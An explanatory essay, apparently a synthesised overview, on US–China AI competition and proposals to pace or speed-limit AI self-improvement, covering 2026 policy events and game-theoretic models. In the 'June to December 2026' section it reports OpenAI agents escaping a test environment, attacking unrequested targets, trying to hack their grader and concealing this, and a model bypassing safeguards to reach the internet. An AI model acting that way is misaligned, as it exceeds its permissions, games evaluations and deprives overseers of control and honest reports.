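# Keeping an AI lead over China while limiting the speed of AI self-improvement

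## The two questions and how they became one in 2026

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. A handful of American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, build most of them, and Chinese companies are some months behind. For years people asked separately how fast developers could safely improve these models and how the United States could stay ahead of China in building them. In 2026 AI systems took over so much of the work of building their successors that some developers asked for a legal limit on it. An American law would bind American companies first, so the two questions became one. In September the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, combined them in the title of a discussion, *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026).

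### Building a frontier model

Developers first pretrain a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, on an enormous body of text and code. The network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and the training program compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error. After weeks or months, the network has broad knowledge but little skill at completing tasks. It gains much of that skill through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, such as repairing a faulty program. A grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the values to make high-scoring attempts more likely. With enough of this training, models can work as agents, which run code and use other software for hours.

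Both stages rely on a long series of experiments. Researchers try a change on a small model, measure the effect, and use it in a larger one if it helps. All of this uses compute, the computing power that a company must divide between research, training runs and paying customers.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides this work into engineering and research and reports how much of each the company's Claude models now do. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says that figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

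In research, the models have progressed most at running experiments towards a goal that someone else has set. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. (These multiples depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so comparing the models with each other and with the human is more informative than the multiples themselves.) The Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports a similar case from outside the big companies. Andrej Karpathy, then an independent researcher, had spent months cutting the training time of a small chatbot to just over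 two hours. In March 2026 he gave the job to an agent, which cut the time to one hour and 39 minutes within about a week. Karpathy had missed the changes the agent made, though he found none of them particularly novel.

Choosing what to work on is harder for the models. In April, Anthropic published a test in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using roughly $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-size models.

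A second test measured judgement directly. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked models for the next step. A separate Claude preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the human had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time. Some jobs in the chain also have little to do with code. The Hindustan Times article mentions negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has yet digitised.

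### AI-assisted research and full recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then help to build the next. In full recursive self-improvement, a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Writers do not always distinguish the two. In June, Anthropic used "recursive self-improvement" to mean the full version, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used it in September for the process already under way.

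Developers say that AI helps build new models but cannot yet build its own successor. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June that AI produces most of the code at major AI companies. That same month, Anthropic wrote of AI that can build its own successor, "We are not there yet". According to the Hindustan Times article, large models could by then build small models on their own and other large models with human help, but none could build its own successor. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that a system able to do so would exist by the end of 2028.

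The difference matters because the work people still do limits how fast the whole can go. If humans do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole can go at most ten times faster, however quickly machines finish the rest, and if humans do a hundredth, the limit is a hundred times. This is known as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it because Claude produces code faster than people can review it. A January report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, described a similar scenario, in which the gain over human-only research could rise ten-fold, then a hundred-fold, then a thousand-fold as AI takes on a larger fraction of the work. If no human step remained, the pace would depend on the supply of compute and the discovery of more efficient methods.

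### A lead, pacing and a speed limit

In this debate, the lead is how far the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, usually measured in months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates it at six to seven months.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. *Should we pace AI self improvement*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, says the biggest question in the pacing debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* explains why people talk about pacing rather than a pause. People in the industry tend to believe that whatever can be invented eventually will be. On that view, an indefinite pause is impractical, but slowing development somewhat might give others time to get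 the safeguards right. ChinaTalk points out that withholding a finished model from the public is different from pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the company.

A speed limit is a measurable cap on how fast AI may be used to improve AI. One form is a waiting period. For a fixed time after training a frontier model, a company may not use that model to make later ones more capable.

Any such rule raises a problem of trust. Two developers might each prefer that both slow down rather than both race, but whichever races alone takes the lead. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had slowed down. Martin calls the American companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, but he describes a milder condition, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't exploit it. A reliable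 way to check on the other side could then be enough. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each would still gain by cheating, so only enforcement would hold them to an agreement.

An American law could provide both checking and enforcement among American companies, but not among Chinese ones, and a rule that binds only one side may give the other the advantage. Anthropic said in June that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, which he regards as critical for global competition.

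### From June to December 2026

In a December 2025 post, OpenAI described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026 according to Scientific American, asked for "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic did not stop its own work, but it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and outsiders could verify it. That would take well-resourced companies in several countries and an agreement on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

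In July employees of AI companies published an open letter under the title "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei took up the phrase two months later.

The same month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share open-source AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' skill at cyberattacks inside an environment that was supposed to contain them. According to Martin, they organised themselves, broke out in order to cheat on their assigned tasks, and concealed what they were doing. Two nonprofits, Redwood Research and METR (which measures what AI systems can do), published an investigation in August. The agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that scored their performance. The attack injured no one and did little economic damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within six to twelve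 months a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

That essay appeared on 12 September. Amodei gave the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace; the other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing part in building the next generation. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

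1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to this step at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this are legally difficult and need government support.
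3. The United States and other democracies seek coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and with due regard to the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Within 24 hours the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him that development should slow, Martin reports. An internal OpenAI model then got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, and the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The White House arranged an incident hotline with China. At the end of September Trump and the heads of the leading companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety, which relies largely on internal and external auditors.

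On 30 November the two companies published proposals within hours of each other. The first, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlined federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still considered a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first.

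*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported the same day that Anthropic had also taken two steps of its own. It had put off pretraining its next model until at least January and adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period for every model that advances the frontier. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that this period could grow over time; Amodei proposed that the law require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

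Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future* later that day. They proposed evolving limits on how far the intelligence of AI systems may exceed that of people. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each successive threshold. Altman and Brockman also complained that OpenAI has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and said that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference between the two plans is that OpenAI wants an agreement among companies to decide, while Anthropic wants the law to decide. Zvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has meanwhile announced that it will admit at least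 some form of embedded evaluators.

Congress had bills to consider within days. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three and singles out the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, as the first to deal directly with pacing and self-improvement. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests advanced models, require companies to stay within limits on capability growth or development inputs. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would gain emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. Most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

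## The case for putting the lead first

The argument for putting the lead first has three premises: advanced AI will determine which states hold military and political power, an authoritarian state that got it first would be dangerous to its own people and to other countries, and a democracy that stays ahead can deter that state. If all three are true, American policy should protect the lead, and anyone who proposes slowing American developers has to show that the United States would still keep its lead.

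Amodei wants a slower pace but fully accepts the first two premises. In June he asked readers to picture a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on making drones and 10 million on weapons research. He compared a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II marines. He also worries about repression, because governments need people to carry out their orders and trained people sometimes refuse unlawful ones, whereas a fully automated drone army could obey every order. He applies this to every government, including America's, and wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons.

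The third premise is less secure. A lead deters a rival only if the rival believes the leader could defeat or punish it, and only if the rival cannot do better by striking before the lead takes effect. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to strike early, in which case a large lead could invite an attack. They describe a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage the AI projects of any country that seems about to gain dominance.

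Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion depends on whose safety counts. In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) distinguishes leaders' duties to their own citizens from the duty to prevent grave harm to anyone. Cibralic argues that catastrophic and irreversible risk should rule out some strategies entirely, and that leaders may favour their own citizens only when choosing among the rest. A government that accepted this could not cite the lead as a reason to risk losing control of AI.

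### From a better model to an advantage

A better model gives a country power only when it is used. *كيف تحافظ أميركا على تفوقها في الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* ("How Does America Maintain Its Superiority in AI?"), an opinion article in the Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad, describes two recent military cases. According to press reports, the US Defense Department used Claude with Palantir's command software to prepare the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. On the first day of the war against Iran, at the end of February, American planners used AI to interpret satellite images, drone data and electronic intelligence. According to the article, the technology enabled more than a thousand precise strikes in the opening hours.

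In both operations, the model was one part of a system that also needed satellites, drones, command software and weapons. Neither opponent had forces or AI comparable to America's. The cases are good evidence that AI makes a strong military faster, but they reveal little about what a model six months better would add against China.

A better model gives an advantage most directly in cyberattack and cyberdefence, because both are carried out in software. Anthropic's Mythos, which appeared in April, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic kept it from the public and gave it to leading software companies so that they could fix their products first. If Chinese models are six to seven months behind, as ChinaTalk estimates, those companies had about that long before a Chinese developer could match Mythos's skill. This is the clearest case of a lead of months improving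 security. The benefit came from using a finished model widely, which a waiting period on building successors would not restrict.

Other fields could follow. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) lists biology, codebreaking, electronic warfare and materials science. Private firms and academics will make most of the discoveries with commercial models, and the discoveries will spread quickly to rivals, so the government has only a short window to turn them into working capabilities. The article calls dominance at the frontier "essential but insufficient". The short window suits codebreaking better than materials science, because an agency could use a new codebreaking method almost at once, while a new material has to be tested and manufactured before it improves any weapon.

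RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* in 2025. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at a wide range of tasks, and it discusses "wonder weapons" that could overwhelm intelligence systems and cyber defences. Matan Chorev, who directs RAND's work on global risks, is more doubtful. He says in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* that both great powers will find AI advantages harder to convert into dominance than they hoped, because they still depend on others for resources, inputs and markets.

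Economic power depends even less on having the best model. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that AI improves continuously and that no single threshold confers a decisive advantage. It argues that the economic gains come from spreading the technology through industry, where China is probably ahead. It notes that China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations. RAND likewise divides the competition into five races. The lead in months measures only the race to reach AGI, and the other four are to gain military power from AI, to adopt it across the economy, to dominate the global AI market and to manage its risks.

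Faster self-improvement could change this assessment. The gap in Amodei's comparison with swordsmen is three years, far more than the present lead. But if AI help made progress six times faster, six months would bring as much progress as three years at today's pace, and a leader might use its advantage before the follower reached the same stage. A short lead is therefore most valuable when AI improves itself quickly, which is what a speed limit is meant to prevent. It is uncertain whether such an acceleration has begun. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, Anthropic's own benchmarking puts its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August.

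### The lead as the goal

The Trump administration wants to stay ahead and sees limits on AI as a handicap. The day after Amodei's September essay appeared, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said that winning would help with the risks. Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News). At the United Nations he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control AI" (Republic World, *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’*).

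Mint's *Trump's AI game plan* reports that on 29 September Trump predicted the AI race would have a winner, a loser and "probably" no second place. He wanted "tremendous self-regulation" by the companies and thought existing law enforcement already provided safeguards. That day he and the heads of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred term for artificial intelligence). Companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it. The Associated Press reported that, besides auditing, the accord covers internal controls and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it.

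The administration does accept that a company may choose to slow down. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that companies can do so when they believe their models are unsafe, according to CoinGape's *President Trump Says US Will Not Stifle AI Growth as Industry Expands*. This position allows Anthropic's voluntary waiting period but not a legal speed limit. It also leaves the cautious company to bear the burden alone, as OpenAI complained after its pause in September.

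If the race has no second place, any lead at the end is enough. But nobody knows when the race will end, or whether it will, so the leader can never treat part of its lead as spare. Trump also says that America leads "by a lot", which weakens his case against a modest limit, because a delay of a few weeks would endanger a large lead less than a small one.

His claim that winning reduces the risks needs an argument, and RAND supplies one in its description of a strategy it calls Acceleration. On this view, constraining AI is more dangerous than AI itself, and competition and rapid trial and error produce safety as a by-product, because customers want products that work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, thinks current American policy mostly fits this description. The reasoning is plausible for failures that developers can see and repair. It is much weaker for failures that leave no second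 chance, or that happen inside a company before customers use the model.

### The lead as time for safety work

Amodei and IFP value the lead for what it lets developers and governments do. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time could not act as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Today's models give researchers something to study. He believes that spending "an extra year or two" on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He adds that coordinated pacing could provide that time without giving up America's lead.

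For that to work, either the coordination has to include China or the lead has to grow. Suppose developers in both countries would otherwise progress at the same pace, with the Americans six months ahead. If the Americans stop, the Chinese catch up after six months. If the Americans halve their pace, the Chinese catch up after twelve months, at a level of progress the Americans would otherwise have reached after six. In general, a leader *L* months ahead that slows to a fraction *s* of its former pace loses its lead after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. By then it has delayed its own progress by *L* months, no matter how gentle the slowdown.

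A delay of a year or two would therefore require a lead at least that long, about two to four times ChinaTalk's estimate of the current lead. This calculation is too pessimistic if Chinese progress depends partly on copying American models, because an American slowdown would then slow China too. Amodei also wants to lengthen the lead by tightening export controls, which he credits with much of America's present advantage. His version of the case for putting the lead first allows a speed limit, and he has asked Congress for one.

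Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes on AI risk, proposes an extreme version of this idea. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) would prefer a global pause of decades. If that proves impossible, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to stop together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest other company lasts, whether two months or six. The pause would come when AI is on the brink of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks). The companies would "burn the lead" on alignment research, then release their own system just before the others caught up. Alexander calls this plan dangerous. It requires the companies to know how far behind their rivals are, and if they are wrong by a few weeks, they could lose either the safety work or the lead.

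His calculation also shows that a law would allow a longer pause. A company that pauses alone can stay ahead only for as long as its lead over the next racing company, which may well be American. If a law bound every American developer, the nearest unrestrained rival would be Chinese, and the pause could last as long as the entire American lead over China.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) thinks a company can stop first without risking so much. It would announce a limited or conditional pause and move its researchers to alignment and products. If nobody followed, it would resume training, having lost only the time the pause lasted. Irving concedes that the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its pause had influenced the others.

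IFP is more reluctant than Amodei to slow anything now. It examined the July open letter, signed by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, and found empirical support for the letter's claim that AI research is moving towards full automation. The letter's claims that this would be dangerous and that pacing is the right answer rest more on qualitative argument. IFP therefore recommends preparing a conditional rule. Policymakers would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for them. If a company crossed it, incentives would steer its computing power and staff towards spreading existing AI more widely, making models safer or strengthening society's defences.

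A cap on the speed of AI self-improvement might need a smaller lead than a general slowdown would. The cap would apply to research that automation had already made much faster, so progress under it could still exceed today's pace. An American company at the cap would lose ground only to a rival that had automated its own research and accepted no limit. IFP still wants to extend the lead, to give the United States "more time and leverage" in managing the risks. Its proposals include controls on chipmaking equipment and a better electricity supply for data centres. The leverage is uncertain, however, because a country far behind may welcome a joint limit that restrains the leader or refuse one that would keep it in second place.

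### The lead as room to choose later

Both positions rest on forecasts. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre describes a dilemma in which a crash programme to reach AGI might spur China to race, while a moratorium might let China pull ahead. In response, a RAND strategy published on 15 September 2026 aims to keep as many options open as possible. Matt Chessen, presenting the strategy in RAND's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026), argues that committing either too early or too late forecloses options.

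The strategy compares seven courses, including Acceleration. Under Dominance, the United States leads and suppresses other programmes. Under Co-Development, it builds safe superintelligence with a consortium that includes China. Under Preparedness, it relies on voluntary commitments, testing and the ability to recover from incidents. Moratorium is a verified global halt above set thresholds. Deterrence combines an American halt with the use of national power to prevent foreign programmes or, if necessary, destroy them. Continuity of Society means hardened settlements where some people could survive if everything else has failed.

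Five unanswered questions determine which course is sensible, as Clark summarises them:

| Open question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is serious danger close? | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development grows |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building and deploying it becomes more attractive | Restrain or suppress it |
| Can states cooperate on restraint? | Cooperative strategies become available | Restraint requires coercion |
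| Can one state gain a decisive advantage and keep it? | Acting alone may be sensible | No state can dictate terms |
| Can technology controls suppress AI programmes? | Deterrence becomes possible | Others can press ahead while one state holds back |

Putting the lead first makes most sense if the answer to the fourth question is yes. Since nobody can yet answer it, RAND would have the government invest in four things that are useful in most cases:

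- A healthy relationship between people and AI, through safety research, tools that preserve human control and a wider sharing of the benefits.
- A security system for AI, with a view of frontier models and computing power at home and abroad, technology for verifying agreements, and expert regulators.
- National security institutions that can respond to AI and make use of it.
- Citizens, companies and officials who are able to respond, with emergency plans ready for a crisis.

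On this view, the United States needs a large enough lead to notice that circumstances have changed, decide what to do and act before a rival forces the choice. That could take months or years, depending on how well the government has prepared, and the country would need the lead until the main uncertainties are resolved. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient without disrupting American progress. This could reduce the lead needed, because a country that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would have less to fear from being briefly behind.

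Keeping options open allows for a speed limit later without requiring one today. Most of the measures RAND recommends are ones a limit would need, above all reliable information about who is training which AI models. Clark's main conclusion is that this preparation is very expensive, and he thinks American policy funds speed while neglecting safety measures.

A government that puts off overseeing its AI industry until it is sure of the danger may also lose the chance to make a credible agreement. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* presents a mathematical model in which two states first choose how closely to oversee their own AI industries, then repeatedly decide whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that does not know what its own industry is doing cannot prove that it is complying, even if it wants to. As AGI comes to seem imminent, there is also less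 time left to punish cheating, so verification does less to deter it.

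## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

Some critics accept the most dramatic premise of the case for prioritising the lead, that superintelligence would let one state dominate all the others, and conclude that no state should race to build it. Katzke and Futerman develop this argument most fully in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They assume, as supporters of a race do, that superintelligence is possible and would be this powerful, without trying to prove either claim, and examine what else would follow.

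### The assumptions behind a race

They argue that a race to superintelligence makes sense only on two assumptions. The first is that the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage over every state without it. That requires a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere before it was complete. It also requires a way to defeat nuclear deterrence, because the United States could not impose its will on a country that can still destroy American cities. The second assumption is that governments act rationally, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would do. A government that did not understand this would have no motive to race.

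Many people who want America to stay ahead do not make all these assumptions. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the wish to keep a general technological advantage over China, which they considered the dominant view in American politics when they wrote. Their argument applies to anyone who believes, as Trump says he does, that the race will have one winner and probably no second place, but it has little force against someone who wants better models for cyberdefence or industry.

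### War, loss of control and tyranny

If China's leaders saw that an American project would soon make their nuclear weapons useless, and they put survival first, they would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. They could use cyberattacks, conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, or even a limited nuclear strike. They would risk retaliation, but they might prefer a limited war to permanent helplessness. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who fell behind regularly entered direct military conflict.

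They consider three ways in which the United States might avoid such an attack. China might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have no one to race against. The United States might hide the project, but its energy use, construction and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety. Espionage makes the problem worse. If Chinese spies can steal the research, American work helps China keep up, and if they cannot, China has more reason to attack.

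The same assumptions make it more likely that the winner loses control of its AI. A system able to defeat the armies of great powers could also defeat the army of its own country. A short lead would give one state a decisive advantage only if AI improved extremely fast around that level of capability, perhaps because it had automated AI research. Researchers would then have very little time to find out whether methods that controlled one model still worked on the next, and a race would draw people and compute away from that work.

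Even a controllable superintelligence would give the few people in command of it a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely, especially if developers had built it quickly, in secret and without public oversight. Even if America won the race, it could lose the liberal democracy it had set out to defend.

The prediction of war is the most disputed part of this argument. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing, but they give reasons to doubt that either country would attack. Leaders who have never encountered superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a programme, and a government would hesitate to bomb a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if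 AI were visibly improving itself rapidly, and they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

The political scientist James Fearon argues that no AI could reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because nobody can rehearse such a strike under real conditions and the defender can use decoys, random movements and systems with no network connection. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). If Fearon is right, superintelligence gives no decisive advantage, and the main reasons for racing and for attacking disappear. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that a false belief in such an advantage could still start a war, because leaders act on what they expect a rival's technology to do.

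Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from the danger of losing control. He argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States use some of its advantage to work on safety and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan works only if China neither attacks beforehand nor refuses the terms afterwards, and if the leading government wants to use its lead for safety. They see little sign of this in the Trump administration. That last point is a reason not to rely on the present government's goodwill, but it is a weaker objection to Amodei's version, in which the law would oblige companies to use some of the time for safety.

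Sarah Kreps thinks a faster race could be safer. In her view, the greatest danger is a long period when governments know that powerful AI is coming but cannot judge how close their rivals are. Faster progress would shorten that period, and AI could then help leaders predict how an opponent would react to a threat. Her argument depends on governments knowing roughly what their rivals are building, through published test results or the scale of their computing, but a race gives each side a reason to hide this information. Without that openness, faster progress would leave governments just as uncertain and give them less time to correct mistakes.

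### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

A government could accept all these dangers and still race because it expected its rival to. Katzke and Futerman believe that the dangers turn the contest from a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. They illustrate it with these payoffs, where higher is better and the American payoff comes first:

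| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their own table has the rows and columns of a trust dilemma only if the reader takes the column player's number first.)

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets nothing by holding back and 1 by racing. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, because neither side can gain by changing course alone.

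Raising just the payoff for racing alone from 2 to 12 would turn this into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government would race whatever it expected the other to do. The disagreement is therefore largely about the value of winning alone. People will rate it above mutual restraint if they expect a controllable American superintelligence and a China that accepts defeat, and far below if they expect a war, a loss of control or a coup.

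The payoffs also determine how much trust each side needs. Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. On average the United States gets 10*p* by holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) by racing, so restraint is better if *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman therefore think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But the threshold depends heavily on how bad it is to be the only one to hold back. If that outcome were worth −15 instead of 0, *p* would have to be above two-thirds. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments put their survival first, and such a government might well fear subjection that much.

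They give their own example in which such a government goes ahead. It sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control and a 20% chance that China would build one if the government didn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so building is the safer course. It would change its mind only if an agreement brought the chance of China building one below 10%.

Whether an agreement could do that depends on whether each side can see that the other is holding back. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and they would supplement satellite monitoring with whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into chips. They rely on a rule from Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's research that arms control works best when inspectors can distinguish military from civilian uses without learning other secrets.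 But Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the RAND collection, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are so similar and so closely connected.

The two pairs disagree less than they seem to, because a giant construction project is easier to recognise than the use of an existing model. Detecting a breach of a speed limit on self-improvement is closer to the harder task, since satellite pictures can reveal a data centre but not whether its chips are answering customers' questions or running AI-designed experiments. Katzke and Futerman also concede that control would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less compute.

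### When the follower has more reason to race

The two states in that table are identical, but the United States is ahead of China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, models one state as the leader and the other as the follower. Each state can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its system safe. A state that pauses slows down but can still win later.

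They set the value of a safe win at 1 and the cost of losing control at *C*, which both states suffer. A state pauses in response to a rival that pauses if

*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1

and in response to a rival that races if

*C* ≥ [*sW* / (1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *q* − 1.

Here *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and *s* is the chance (0.85) that a racing winner avoids catastrophe. *W* measures how much the loser forfeits, from 0 to 1. *B* is the benefit of extra speed, which shrinks as the outcome becomes harder to predict from the states' capabilities.

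With a winner that takes everything (*W* = 1) and a fairly predictable contest (*B* = 1.5), these formulas give the following results:

| Outcome | Cost *C* if the states are level | Cost *C* if the leader has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.0 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Leader pauses, follower races | Does not occur | 1.0 to 3.7 |
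| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

When the states are level, the dilemma a government faces depends on how bad it thinks losing control would be compared with how good a safe win would be. If it thinks losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad, it faces a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, it faces Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. A large lead makes trust matter less, but it creates a range in which the follower won't pause when the leader does, because the follower's best chance of winning is to hurry while the leader is being careful. The leader still prefers to pause, even though its chance of winning drops from 90% to about 67%, because it will probably win anyway and racing would add a risk of catastrophe.

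This gives both sides some support. American restraint can be rational even if China races, but only if the lead is large enough and the government is worried enough about a loss of control. Both thresholds are lower if the loser gives up less, so anything that makes second place more tolerable also makes a pause easier to sustain.

Leaders' beliefs about the danger matter more than its true size. Roussel and colleagues think governments are taking the danger more seriously, citing the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and President Biden's order that developers share safety test results. But Trump rescinded that order soon after he took office, so concern among experts and the public has not moved American policy steadily in one direction. The model also leaves out the option of continuing development while putting more effort into safety, which is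 the choice a speed limit represents. Roussel and colleagues guess that this would be rational only in very specific circumstances.

### Leaks and the missing finish line

All these games end when somebody wins, but in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that competition in AI will end at all. They contrast it with the space race, which had a clear finish on the Moon. Military AI keeps gaining capabilities, and weapons have always spread from one great power to others. A state could make a temporary advantage permanent only by conquering its rival, disabling it or threatening it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson want politicians who talk about winning to say openly whether they mean any of these.

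They also argue that racing speeds up the competition, because rivals learn from each other's advances. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed rivals that the approach worked and was worth pursuing. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

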